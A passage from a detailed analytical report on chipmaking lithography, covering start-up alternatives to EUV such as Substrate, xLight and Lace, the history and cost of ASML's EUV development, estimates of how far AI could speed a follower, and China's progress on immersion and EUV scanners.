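Substrate hopes customers will send it finished designs in 2028. Patel and colleagues estimate that, in the best case, it would take two years to mature the process, one to design chips and one to reach volume, which means late 2029. Experts cited in 莊's *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一* expect at least five more years. Substrate plans to use the tools in its own factories instead of selling them, so they would not help TSMC or Samsung make more chips. Substrate expects an advanced factory to cost about $50 billion by 2030, 500 times what the company had raised by its launch.

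Inversion Semiconductor, another San Francisco start-up, is at a much earlier stage. It wants to use a powerful laser to turn gas into plasma and produce fast electrons, which would emit light close to X-rays as they swing through magnets. 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports that Inversion had raised $500,000 from investors and won a $750,000 US government award, shared with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The company aims for 500 million light pulses a second, 10,000 times as many as ASML's source, and chipmaking 15 times as fast. The extra pulses would not necessarily provide more light, because each could be weaker. The laser is still about 30 metres long, and Inversion says even a test scanner is several years away.

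### Free-electron lasers and xLight

The Californian company xLight, founded in 2021, wants to replace only the light source of an EUV scanner. Each ASML scanner makes its own light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. xLight would build one accelerator outside the factory and send its light to many scanners, which chipmakers would still have to buy from ASML.

In a free-electron laser, an accelerator brings electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swing from side to side and emit light with a wavelength of

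λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

where λᵤ is the distance over which the magnets repeat, γ is the electrons' energy divided by their rest energy, and K measures the strength of the magnets. With a repeat of 3 cm and a K of 1, electrons of about 660 million electronvolts produce EUV light at 13.5 nm. Raising their energy by about 40% halves the wavelength.

The light acts on the electrons, slowing some and speeding up others until they gather in thin bunches one wavelength apart. The electrons in a bunch emit in step, so the intensity of their light grows with the square of their number. After the undulator, the electrons pass back through the accelerator when its field slows them, and they return most of their energy to the field for the next batch.

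*FELs and the Future of Lithography*, by Black, Nguyen and colleagues, compares the electricity needed to supply eight scanners with EUV light. Tin sources would draw 8.8 megawatts and give each scanner 500 watts of light, while a free-electron laser would draw 4 megawatts and give each one 2,000 watts. All four authors work for xLight, and these are design figures. Free-electron lasers have long worked in research laboratories, but a chip factory would need this one to deliver 16 kilowatts of EUV light almost without interruption.

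Four times the light would increase a scanner's output less than fourfold, because the scanner also spends time moving and changing wafers. If this takes 8 seconds per wafer, a scanner that processes 230 wafers an hour would reach about 360, a gain of nearly 60%. One that uses a higher dose and processes 75 an hour would reach 200. Patel and colleagues expect stage speed and mirror heating to limit the gain. ASML is also making its own scanners faster, which could narrow xLight's advantage before xLight has a product.

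xLight's *Utility-Scale Light For The Whole Fab* gives both 12 and 16 as the number of scanners that one system could supply. At a gain of 60%, each system would add as much output as 7 to 10 new scanners. That would be a valuable addition to the 110 that ASML may build in 2028, but a factory without EUV scanners would gain nothing. A single fault in the accelerator could also stop all 12 or 16 scanners, so a chipmaker would probably want a second accelerator in reserve.

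Under a letter of intent in late 2025, the US Commerce Department would give xLight up to $150 million and receive $150 million of its equity, according to Manufacturing Dive. *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025) cites a report that this could make the government xLight's largest shareholder. NIST announced the final award, to build a prototype in Albany, New York, on 2 June 2026 (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*). xLight had not exposed a wafer by October 2025, and *The Latest News In Lithography* (LaPedus) described its technology as still in research and development at the time of the award.

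A smaller change would be to keep the tin source and replace its carbon dioxide laser. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is developing thulium lasers for this purpose, and Brendan Reagan, a researcher there, told Semiconductor Engineering that they could be 5 to 10 times more efficient. This approach would also depend on ASML's scanners.

### Wavelengths shorter than 13.5 nm

At a wavelength of 6.7 nm, optics with the aperture of today's low-NA scanners could print a half-pitch of about 5.7 nm, finer than High-NA EUV can. But each photon would carry twice the energy, and a feature half as wide covers a quarter of the area, so exposing that feature with the same number of photons would take eight times the dose. That is twice the increase in light that xLight promises.

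The plasma source would need an element other than tin, probably gadolinium, and the mirrors would need new coatings because today's coatings reflect well only near 13.5 nm. Academic researchers have made more progress on resists. They deposited thin films of metal atoms linked by organic molecules and showed that metals such as zinc absorb light of about 6 nm and release electrons that set off the required reaction. 3DTested's *Beyond EUV chipmaking tech pushes soft X-ray lithography closer to challenging Hyper-NA* lists source power and masks among the problems the researchers did not solve.

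Interest has grown nonetheless. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–SPIE ALP* reports that many had seen these wavelengths "almost as a joke" before a 2026 conference. IBM's Alan Gabor presented a lithography roadmap there that runs to 2040. Work on that timescale will not relieve a shortage of EUV scanners this decade.

### Lace Lithography's atom beams

Lace Lithography, a European start-up, wants to print with atoms instead of light. Atoms also behave as waves, but their wavelengths are very short, about 0.06 nm for helium in a room-temperature beam, so diffraction would hardly limit feature size. Neutral atoms do not repel one another as electrons do, so a dense beam should blur less than an electron beam.

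The same neutrality makes atoms hard to steer with electric or magnetic fields. Solid materials stop atoms, so a mask for them needs open holes. A simple stencil cannot print a closed ring, because the piece in the middle would fall out. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the pattern between masks or by arranging the holes so that the atom waves combine into the desired shape.

*Lace Lithography replaces EUV lithography with 10x smaller atom beams*, published on an investment website, presents the beam's size as Lace's main advantage and quotes one of its investors, the venture firm Atomico. A narrow beam does not show that a tool has good overlay, few defects or adequate speed. If each 10 nm square needs about 144 atoms, the number the earlier counting argument gives for reliable printing, exposing half of each wafer at 100 wafers an hour takes roughly 1.5 million billion atoms a second.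 A production tool would have to send atoms through the mask at that rate without clogging or bending it.

### Directed self-assembly

Directed self-assembly adds a step to another printing method. Chemists join two polymers that repel each other into a single chain. When heated, the two polymers cannot separate completely, so they settle into alternating stripes or small cylinders whose pitch depends on the chain's length. A scanner first prints a coarse guide that sets where the stripes form. For example, guide lines at a pitch of 84 nm, which an immersion scanner can print, could direct a polymer with a pitch of 28 nm to form three lines per guide line. An etch then removes one of the two polymers.

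Polymer self-assembly could replace the sidewall films of SADP or SAQP, but the stripes would still need cuts. Some chains also settle in the wrong arrangement and leave defects. The method may be more useful for repairing EUV patterns, because the polymers can smooth rough lines and make ragged holes rounder. If that allowed a lower dose, each EUV scanner could process more wafers. Patel and colleagues expect Intel to use the method alongside High-NA EUV on its 14A process.

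### Distance from a working chip

| Method | Best result so far | What is missing for a working chip |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity X-ray | IBM's chips in the 1990s | Nothing at the feature sizes of that time |
| Substrate | Company images of 12 nm lines and holes | Many aligned layers, with suitable resists and no damage to transistors |
| xLight | Design and planned prototype | A working source connected to an ASML scanner |
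| 6.7 nm light | Laboratory tests of resists | A strong source, mirrors and masks |
| Lace | Claims about beam size | A demonstration of masks, overlay and speed |
| Inversion | Early work on the source | A source and a test scanner |

Directed self-assembly is not in the table because it cannot make a chip without a scanner. Of the new exposure tools, Substrate's is probably closest to printing a simple working circuit, since it already exposes wafers. xLight may still reach volume production sooner, because chipmakers could keep their existing scanners, masks and much of their process. Substrate has to develop a tool, a manufacturing process and a factory at the same time.

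## How long EUV took to develop

Thirty-four years passed between the first EUV image, in 1985, and the first phone containing a chip printed with EUV. This history is the best evidence of how long a second developer would need, though a second developer could skip the years spent finding money and comparing rival methods. Other years were spent on problems that anyone building such a machine has to solve.

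### From the first image to the first products

In the early 1980s, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT had trouble making the masks for proximity X-ray lithography, so he decided to project a reduced image with mirrors instead. His group printed its first lines in 1985. Kinoshita (2005) recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* that when he reported them the next year, his audience did not believe that anyone could form an image by bending X-rays. The lines had a resolution of only 4 micrometres, according to Naulleau (2019) in *EUV Lithography*. By 1990, AT&T had printed features of 50 nm.

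Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a similar method in 1988 and met an equally hostile audience. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, describes how William Brinkman of Bell Labs then persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund the work at its laboratories. The table lists the main steps after that.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Intel, Motorola and AMD form the consortium EUV LLC, and ASML starts its own programme |
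| 2001 | ASML assigns a small team to build a prototype |
| 2006 | ASML ships two demonstration tools, to imec and a university in Albany, New York |
| 2008 | Albany makes the first full-field test chips |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first pre-production scanner, the NXE:3100, to Samsung |
| 2013 | ASML ships its first production scanner, the NXE:3300 |
| 2018 | Chipmakers invest heavily in EUV factories |
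| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones with EUV-printed chips |

### What it cost

EUV LLC planned to spend $250 million over three years, according to Intel. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that $130 million of this was cash for government researchers' salaries and the rest was other aid. *EUV LLC* (Gwyn and Wurm, 2008) records that the programme eventually ran for six years, and Sandia Lab News puts its cost at $300 million.

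In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research over five years. Samsung and TSMC committed €276 million each, which leaves €828 million for Intel. Some of the money was for tools to handle 450 mm wafers, according to ASML. The three companies also paid €3.85 billion for 23% of ASML's shares, but ASML returned all of that money to its other shareholders, so it did not fund EUV.

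The €1.38 billion that customers contributed was a small part of the total. ASML spent €7.0 billion on research and development across all its products from 2015 to 2019. If only a third of that went to EUV, ASML's spending on it in those years would have been about €2.3 billion, not counting earlier years or what suppliers spent themselves.

### The light source

The source was the main cause of delay after 2006. Its developers chose tin as the fuel and a carbon dioxide laser to heat it that year, according to Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*. The source works as follows:

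1. Gas pressure forces molten tin through a nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into droplets about 27 micrometres wide. Some 50,000 of them fly past the laser's focus every second, at about 80 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, hits each droplet and spreads it into a thin target about 400 micrometres wide.
3. The main laser pulse, which is equally wide, heats the tin into a plasma that emits light at 13.5 nm.
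4. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the scanner.

The first sources had no pre-pulse. A droplet is much smaller than the laser's focus, so most of the light missed it, and dense liquid tin is also a poor target. Adding a pre-pulse to spread the tin out solved both problems. The table combines figures from Fomenkov and from *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017). The usable share is what remains after the source holds some power in reserve to even out weak pulses.

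| Source | Laser power on the tin | Converted to EUV | Usable share | EUV power delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At customers, 2011 | 8 kW | 0.8% | 55% | 10 W |
| In development, 2013 | 12 kW | 2.5% | 70% | 50 W |
| At customers from late 2017 | 21.5 kW | 6.0% | 90% | 250 W |

Laser power rose 2.7-fold, conversion efficiency 7.5-fold and the usable share 1.6-fold. Better targets therefore increased output more than stronger lasers did. The three gains multiply to 33, but delivered power rose only 25-fold because some light is lost at the collector and in the vessel's gas.

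These improvements appeared in the laboratory before they reached customers. The first NXE:3300 sources delivered just over 40 W in mid-2014, and a modified source held 210 W for an hour by early 2016. Fomenkov says a product usually follows a research demonstration by about two years.

The required source power also rose. Kinoshita wrote in 2005 that sources produced about 10 W and needed 115 W to expose 100 wafers an hour. By 2017, Fomenkov and colleagues put the requirement for the same speed at more than 200 W, probably because resists needed more light than researchers had hoped. Sources at customer sites still delivered only 10 W in 2011, but that was steady power with a controlled dose, while the 2005 figure was probably a laboratory result, so the matching figures don't rule out progress in between.

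Tin from the plasma also coats the collector. Hydrogen flowing through the vessel slows the fast tin ions, carries away heat and turns tin on the collector into a gas that pumps can remove. On the NXE:3300B, the collector still lost 0.6% of its reflectivity per billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 2.6% per day of continuous running, and replacing the collector stopped the machine for 120 hours. By 2019 ASML had cut the loss to 0.15% per billion pulses and the replacement time to 28 hours, at three times the power.

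ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W source in April 2025, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The source uses 100,000 droplets a second and two pre-pulses, one to flatten each droplet and one to thin it out. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech* predicts that the source will take years to reach the market.

### Mirrors, resists, masks and uptime

Mirrors were the hardest problem at first. A scanner with ten reflections between the source and the wafer delivers only about 2% of the light, even if each mirror reflects 67%. The mirror surfaces also have to follow a complicated curve to within half a nanometre. Around 1990, the best polishers could get to within about 8 nm, and their work was "an art not a science", according to a slide from the EUV Lithography Symposium (2016).

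Progress on the mirrors depended on measurement, because polishers could only correct errors they could detect. Kinoshita received mirrors accurate to 1.5 and 1.8 nm in 1993. A Livermore researcher then devised an instrument that compared the mirror with a nearly perfect spherical wave from a glass fibre, which kept errors in the instrument's own optics out of the measurement. By 2000, mirrors were accurate to 0.3 nm. Zeiss later showed that it could make the mirrors for ASML's machines, and optics came off the list of critical problems.

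Resists improved more slowly. In test results at a 16 nm half-pitch that Fomenkov reproduces, the best resist of 2013 needed a dose of 50 millijoules per cm² and left a line roughness of 4.4 nm. By 2017 the dose had fallen to 21, but roughness had risen to 5.5 nm. The 2019 resist needed a dose of 37 and left a roughness of 3.5 nm. Chemists could easily trade one property for the other, but they took six years to improve a combined measure of resolution, roughness and dose by a factor of two.

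A particle that lands on a mask prints the same defect in every field of every wafer. ASML aimed for fewer than one new particle per 10,000 wafers, and had roughly reached that by 2019 by using cleaner parts and a flow of hydrogen. The alternative is a pellicle, a thin film in front of the mask that holds particles out of focus. But nearly everything absorbs EUV light, and the light crosses the film twice, on its way to the mask and back. The film available in 2018 let through 83% on each crossing, or 69% in total. Chipmakers therefore had to either lose almost a third of their light or work without a pellicle and rely on the scanner being clean.

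Uptime improved last. By October 2012, six NXE:3100 scanners had exposed just over 23,000 wafers at customer sites, according to ASML. That is about 3,800 each, which would take 31 hours at the 2018 rate of 125 wafers an hour. Customers' scanners exposed about 2 million wafers from 2011 to 2017 and another 2.5 million by around mid-2019. By then, source availability had passed 85%, short of the 90% or more that ASML promised with its next model.

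### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Expected production | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV LLC, 1997 | early 2000s | 2019 | more than 15 years |
| Jos Benschop, head of ASML's early programme | 2006 | 2019 | 13 years |
| Industry roadmap cited by Kinoshita, 2005 | 2009 | 2019 | 10 years |
| ASML's High-NA forecast, 2022 | 2025 | 2026 | about 1 year |

The early forecasts failed because the industry assumed that the light source only needed scaling up. When it expected production in four years, its sources produced less than a tenth of the power it thought it needed, and even that target was too low. ASML's forecasts for High-NA, which kept the same kind of source and many other parts, were much more accurate. Anyone developing EUV after ASML will probably make large forecasting errors until a complete machine runs reliably, and small ones afterwards.

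### How much of the time was waiting

Before 1997, EUV developers mostly lacked money and support. Kinoshita says only three institutes were working on EUV in the late 1980s, and that US government funding began in 1993. Researchers also kept working on proximity X-ray lithography alongside EUV, according to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*. But more money could not have bought good mirrors in 1988, because nobody could measure them at the time.

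From 1997 to 2006, uncertainty about which lithography method to use still slowed EUV development. When the EUV-LLC consortium formed, there was no clear winner among 193 nm light, X-rays, electron beams and EUV, according to Semiconductor Digest. ASML joined the consortium in 1999 while also developing an electron-beam method called SCALPEL (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999). Immersion scanners and multipatterning then let chipmakers manage without EUV for longer than expected, so they had less reason to hurry.

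After 2010, the reasons for the delay were mainly technical. ASML had a design and customers, and from 2012 it also had funding from those customers, but products made with EUV did not go on sale until nine years after the first pre-production scanner.

A reasonable guess is that waiting accounts for 8 of the 12 years before 1997, 4 of the next 9 and 1 of the last 13. That leaves about 21 years of necessary work. The split for the early years is the least certain, because engineers outside the project were improving mirrors and lasers while a lack of funds delayed EUV.

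### What a second developer can skip

A follower benefits most from knowing which design works. Early researchers considered wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm and several ways to make the light. A follower can start with 13.5 nm, molybdenum and silicon mirrors, tin droplets, a pre-pulse and hydrogen. Its backers also have less reason to hesitate, because they know the combination works in a factory.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that EUV's development left a long record of papers, patents and conference proceedings. This record helps with the details. Fomenkov and colleagues, for example, give the size, speed and spacing of the droplets, but they attribute the most important gains in the droplet generator's lifetime to materials science without naming the materials.

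Former employees can fill some of these gaps. Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?* reports that Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light source technology, has joined the Chinese effort. A follower can also use second-hand parts to get a prototype running before it can make its own, but those parts cannot supply a production line. ASML's engineers can now simulate the plasma in three dimensions and check the results against measurements. A follower with similar software could rule out many bad targets without building them.

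A lack of money is unlikely to hold back a state-backed follower. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* judged that Chinese toolmakers probably had more subsidies available than they could use efficiently.

### What a second developer must still do

ASML bought much of its EUV scanner from companies that were already the best in their fields. It relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each scanner has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A latecomer cut off from these companies by export controls has to replace Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf as well as ASML. It also cannot steal a complete set of plans, because no single detailed blueprint of an EUV scanner exists, according to a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't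 produced a single chip*.

Polishers also need skills that a drawing cannot give them. Even with a design that specifies a mirror accurate to 0.3 nm, they have to learn how their own tools wear and where their measurements are unreliable. Former employees can teach some of this, but an expert on light sources cannot train mirror polishers.

Many tests also have to run in real time and in order. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner adds fewer than one particle per 10,000 wafers, engineers must expose about 30,000 wafers without finding a single added particle. This takes ten days at 125 wafers an hour, but ASML's six pre-production machines together had not exposed that many wafers almost two years after the first one shipped. A weak light source therefore slows down every other part of the work. Endurance tests are slow even on a good machine. Running 100 billion pulses, roughly the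 life of a collector in 2019, takes 23 days of continuous operation.

Chipmakers then have to learn to use the scanner. Benschop says this took one or two process generations, during which they adapted masks, resists and design software to one another. The follower's customers will have fewer surprises, because other chipmakers have shown which layers benefit from EUV, but will still have to reach a good yield on their own machines.

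The next table applies these arguments to each stage. The follower's figures are estimates for a well-funded national programme without access to ASML's suppliers.

| Stage | First time | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Research to a complete prototype | 21 years (1985–2006) | 3 to 5 years |
| Prototype to pre-production scanner | 4 years (2006–2010) | 2 to 4 years |
| Pre-production scanner to products on sale | 9 years (2010–2019) | 4 to 7 years |
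| Total | 34 years | 9 to 16 years |

The first stage shrinks most because it contained nearly all the waiting and the choice of design. The two later stages shrink much less because they were mainly building, testing and repair. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* gives a similar range, 10 to 15 years at best. China already has a prototype, so it is partway through that period.

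A government that urgently wants chips could accept a slower scanner. ASML's light sources reached 80 W about three years before it shipped 250 W sources, so a follower that settled for 80 W could save part of that time. It would need roughly three times as many scanners for the same output, and developing masks and resists and improving yield would take just as long.

### How far AI could shorten the work

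There is little direct evidence on how much AI can speed up the development of a machine like this, so the best way to estimate it is to look at what each part of the work involves. AI systems could help most with tasks done on a computer, such as searching the literature, designing optics, simulating plasma and writing control software. They should also help develop the light source, because a test of a new target takes milliseconds and an automated test stand could try thousands of pulse shapes in a day.

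Resists are another good candidate, because AI could propose compounds and a laboratory with an EUV beam could test many of them in parallel. AI would help less with mirrors, because even if software plans the polishing and interprets the measurements, someone still has to build the polishing and coating machines and run each mirror through them repeatedly. It would help least with particle counts, collector lifetimes and uptime. AI could find the cause of a failure sooner, and more test machines would help, but the follower has to build those machines first.

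As an illustration, suppose that 40% of a follower's time goes on design and analysis, which AI makes five times faster, and 60% on physical work, which it makes 1.3 times faster by choosing better experiments. The total becomes

0.4 / 5 + 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.54

of the original, or about 5 to 9 years instead of 9 to 16. Making the design work instantaneous would save only another year or so. Doubling the speed of the physical work, instead of raising it by 30%, would bring the total down to between three and a half and six years. That would take more test machines, faster construction and suppliers that expand together, and AI could help with these only as quickly as people or robots can build them.

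## China's own immersion and EUV scanners

China is developing both immersion and EUV scanners. The immersion machines are more urgent because SMIC makes its advanced chips on immersion scanners imported from ASML. A state-owned company began building immersion scanners in small numbers in 2026. The EUV programme has a prototype that produces light, but nobody has reported a working chip made with it.

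### Dependence on imported immersion scanners

Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, estimates in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that China imported about 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of these machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. That number probably covers only immersion scanners, since two years of imports at Brown's rate would explain the increase. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* says China has about 1,400 ASML DUV systems of all types.

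Until recently, China's main scanner maker was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, which sells dry machines. iXBT's *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026) reports that SMEE showed a new platform for older chip layers in November 2026 and said the platform's overlay and speed were approaching those of foreign rivals. A government contract SMEE won in December 2025 suggests a wider gap. Tom's Hardware reports that the contract specified a 248 nm scanner with an overlay error of 15 nm, at least six times that of ASML's current immersion machines. SMEE also announced an immersion scanner in 2023, but no chipmaker has put it into use.

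### Aishengna's immersion scanner

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The next day, Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

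Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital. Reuters' source said the company had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the toolmaker SiCarrier. None of these companies has confirmed the reports, but records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner since September 2025. The *Financial Times* compared its design with a machine ASML released in 2008. Analysts at the bank UBS think China's lithography programme is roughly where ASML was in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

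Reuters' source said Aishengna's machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. TrendForce, citing The Information, reports that most of the machine's parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers have slowed production. Japan could therefore delay production further by restricting exports of those parts.

The scanner probably also has only one wafer stage, the moving platform that holds the wafer, according to The Korea Herald's *China's homegrown DUV jolts chip industry, but yield test looms*. ASML's scanners have had two since about 2001, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. An ASML machine processes 295 wafers an hour. If measuring takes as long as exposing, a similar machine with one stage would process about 150. Twenty of them would do the work of ten ASML scanners, or about a ninth of what China imports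 in a year.

Overlay is a harder problem for multipatterning. If Aishengna's scanner had an overlay error of 3 nm, two exposures aligned to the same layer below would be misaligned with each other by about 4.2 nm, more than the 3 nm that Patel considers tolerable between layers. Such a machine could still print 28 nm chips and the coarser layers of 7 nm chips, and SMIC could keep its ASML scanners for the finest layers.

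Shim Dae-yong, a former SK hynix vice president, told the Korea Herald that proving the machine in production would take at least two to three years. SK hynix needed that long to get useful yields from ASML's immersion scanners. He thinks initial yields on advanced chips could be as low as 10 to 20%. UBS expects China to make immersion scanners in high volume in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031. Brown does not expect China to build enough good scanners to expand its AI chip production much until sometime in the 2030s. Both forecasts could be right, because a scanner that works well for 28 nm chips may be too inaccurate for AI processors.

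### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built an EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, finished in early 2025, fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers on the team reverse-engineered the company's technology, and the team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. Most older ASML machines are DUV scanners, which use lenses, so their parts probably helped more with stages and controls than with EUV mirrors.

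The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to Asia Times' summary. Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved, which employed thousands of engineers. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* opens by claiming that the machine can produce advanced chips, but later contradicts this.

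The account relies on anonymous sources. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-aligned newspaper, criticised it but did not deny that the laboratory exists. News reports in July and October 2026 still described a machine that had not produced any chips. Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this.

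### Light sources

Several Chinese groups are working on the light source and have published more figures than anyone else in the programme. In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a source that uses a laser and tin droplets, as ASML's does. The company claims more than 15 W of EUV light, over 100 hours of continuous running and 90% domestic components, but it did not switch the machine on at the exhibition.

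The claimed power means little without knowing where Langdao measured it. ASML measures at the intermediate focus, the point where the light enters the scanner. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured at the plasma, before some of the light is lost on its way to that point.

Langdao's specifications support this suspicion. Its laser delivers 1,000 W and converts a little over 2% of that into EUV light, which gives about 20 W at the plasma. In ASML's sources from 2011 to 2017, only 22 to 28% of the controlled output at the plasma reached the scanner. If Langdao had measured its 15 W where the light enters the scanner, its plasma would have to emit 54 to 70 W. That would require a conversion efficiency of 5 to 7%, about as good as ASML's.

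If the 15 W is at the plasma, a scanner would receive only 3 or 4 W. Fomenkov and colleagues considered 200 W necessary for 100 wafers an hour, so 3 or 4 W would be enough for about two. ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 W at the focus in 2007, and the power of its sources at customer sites rose 25-fold between 2011 and late 2017. At that pace, Langdao would need about eight years to reach 250 W, but it expects to be ready for mass production in three to five. It is also developing a more powerful source, which has passed a proof of principle, according to 배 in *中 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년*. Langdao has not disclosed that source's power, so the company may be further along than the prototype suggests.

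EUVIC Optics, another start-up, raised about $7 million in November 2026. It plans to use solid-state rather than carbon dioxide lasers and to build the collector from many small mirrors, according to iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026). It has also widened the nozzles that release the tin so they clog less often. Its founder says the prototype is already good enough for inspecting chips and developing resists.

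Lin Nan, the former ASML scientist, also uses a solid-state laser. His team converted 3.42% of the laser's light into EUV and calculates that 6% is possible. ASML's sources reached 2.5% in 2013 and 6.0% by 2017, so on this measure the team is only about a decade behind. But a production source also needs a powerful laser. If the other losses were the same as ASML's, delivering 250 W at an efficiency of 3.42% would take about 38 kW of laser power on the tin, compared with ASML's 21.5 kW. Several groups may have chosen solid-state lasers because Chinese companies have a lot of experience with them.

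Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a discharge source. A laser vaporises tin, and a strong electric current heats the vapour into plasma. Chinese media put its output at about 100 W. If that figure is also measured at the plasma, and a similar share of the power reaches a scanner, it would be enough for 11 to 14 wafers an hour. Some analysts think the method will be hard to scale up, and chipmakers usually use it to inspect masks and test resists.

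Tsinghua University has proposed a much larger source, a storage ring 100 to 150 metres around. The electrons would travel in bunches shorter than the wavelength of EUV light and so emit in step, as in a free-electron laser. The ring would reuse its electrons on each lap instead of accelerating new ones. One ring might supply several scanners, but the idea is still an academic project. Like xLight's accelerator, it would replace only the light source.

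### Mirrors, stages, masks and resists

Chinese media report that the Changchun Institute of Optics makes the programme's mirrors and SMEE assembles the complete machine. The accounts give no figures for the mirrors' accuracy or reflectivity, so it is impossible to say how far the institute is behind Zeiss. Reuters' sources considered the optics a major remaining problem.

Small shortfalls are costly because the light strikes so many mirrors. If each mirror reflected 60% of the light instead of 67%, ten of them would deliver only a third as much. Errors in the surface also scatter light away from where it belongs. For small errors, the share that stays in the right place after one mirror is roughly

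share = exp(−(4πσ / λ)²)

where σ is the typical height error. ASML's low-NA scanners form the image with six mirrors. If each had an independent error of 0.3 nm, which American researchers achieved by 2000, 63% of the light would stay in place. At 0.5 nm, only 27% would, and the rest would blur the pattern. Polishers who are a fifth of a nanometre short of a 26-year-old result would therefore have mirrors that are almost useless for making chips.

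The stages are easier to develop, because Aishengna and SMEE can learn from their DUV machines. However, an EUV stage has to work in a vacuum, and its overlay must be around 1 nm. Having only a single stage would slow an early EUV scanner less than it would an immersion scanner. If a weak source takes two minutes to expose a wafer, another 12 seconds for measuring adds only 10% to the total time.

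With low-power light sources such as EUVIC's, Chinese chemists could test resists and mask makers could look for defects years before a complete scanner is ready. But The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, who says that controlling particles and the hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of experience. Engineers can gain that experience only by running complete scanners.

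The table compares the best public Chinese results with the dates when ASML or its suppliers reached a similar point.

| Part | China's latest reported result | Comparable stage in the West |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EUV machine | Produces light, no chips (2025) | About 2006 |
| Laser source, power | 15 W, probably at the plasma (2026) | Before 2007 |
| Laser source, efficiency | 3.42% in a laboratory (2025) | Between 2013 and 2017 |
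| Mirrors | No figures | 0.3 nm accuracy by 2000 |
| Immersion scanner | In tests at SMIC (2025) | 2004 to 2008 |

### Forecasts and the interests behind them

Forecasts of Chinese EUV differ partly because they predict different achievements. Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" is vague, because ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Ahn thinks China could demonstrate an EUV system once but is unlikely to have one fit for high-volume production within a decade.

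| Forecaster | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Light source in mass production | 2029 to 2031 |
| Patel | Pre-commercial EUV tools | By 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | Catching up with ASML | 2034 to 2039 |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV | Not before 2036 |
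| Ahn | EUV in high-volume production | Unlikely before 2036 |

A first chip in 2030 would fit nearly every forecast in the table. The official target of 2028 is harder to believe. ASML's demonstration machines made full-field test chips about two years after they shipped, but ASML already had working optics from Zeiss.

The shortest estimate of the gap is in CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven*, which reports that several participants in a discussion thought China was closer to two years behind the United States in chipmaking equipment than ten. That might be right for etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers already provide more than 40% of what Chinese factories buy, but it does not match China's record in lithography. In 2019, CSET predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, and seven years later that still looks right.

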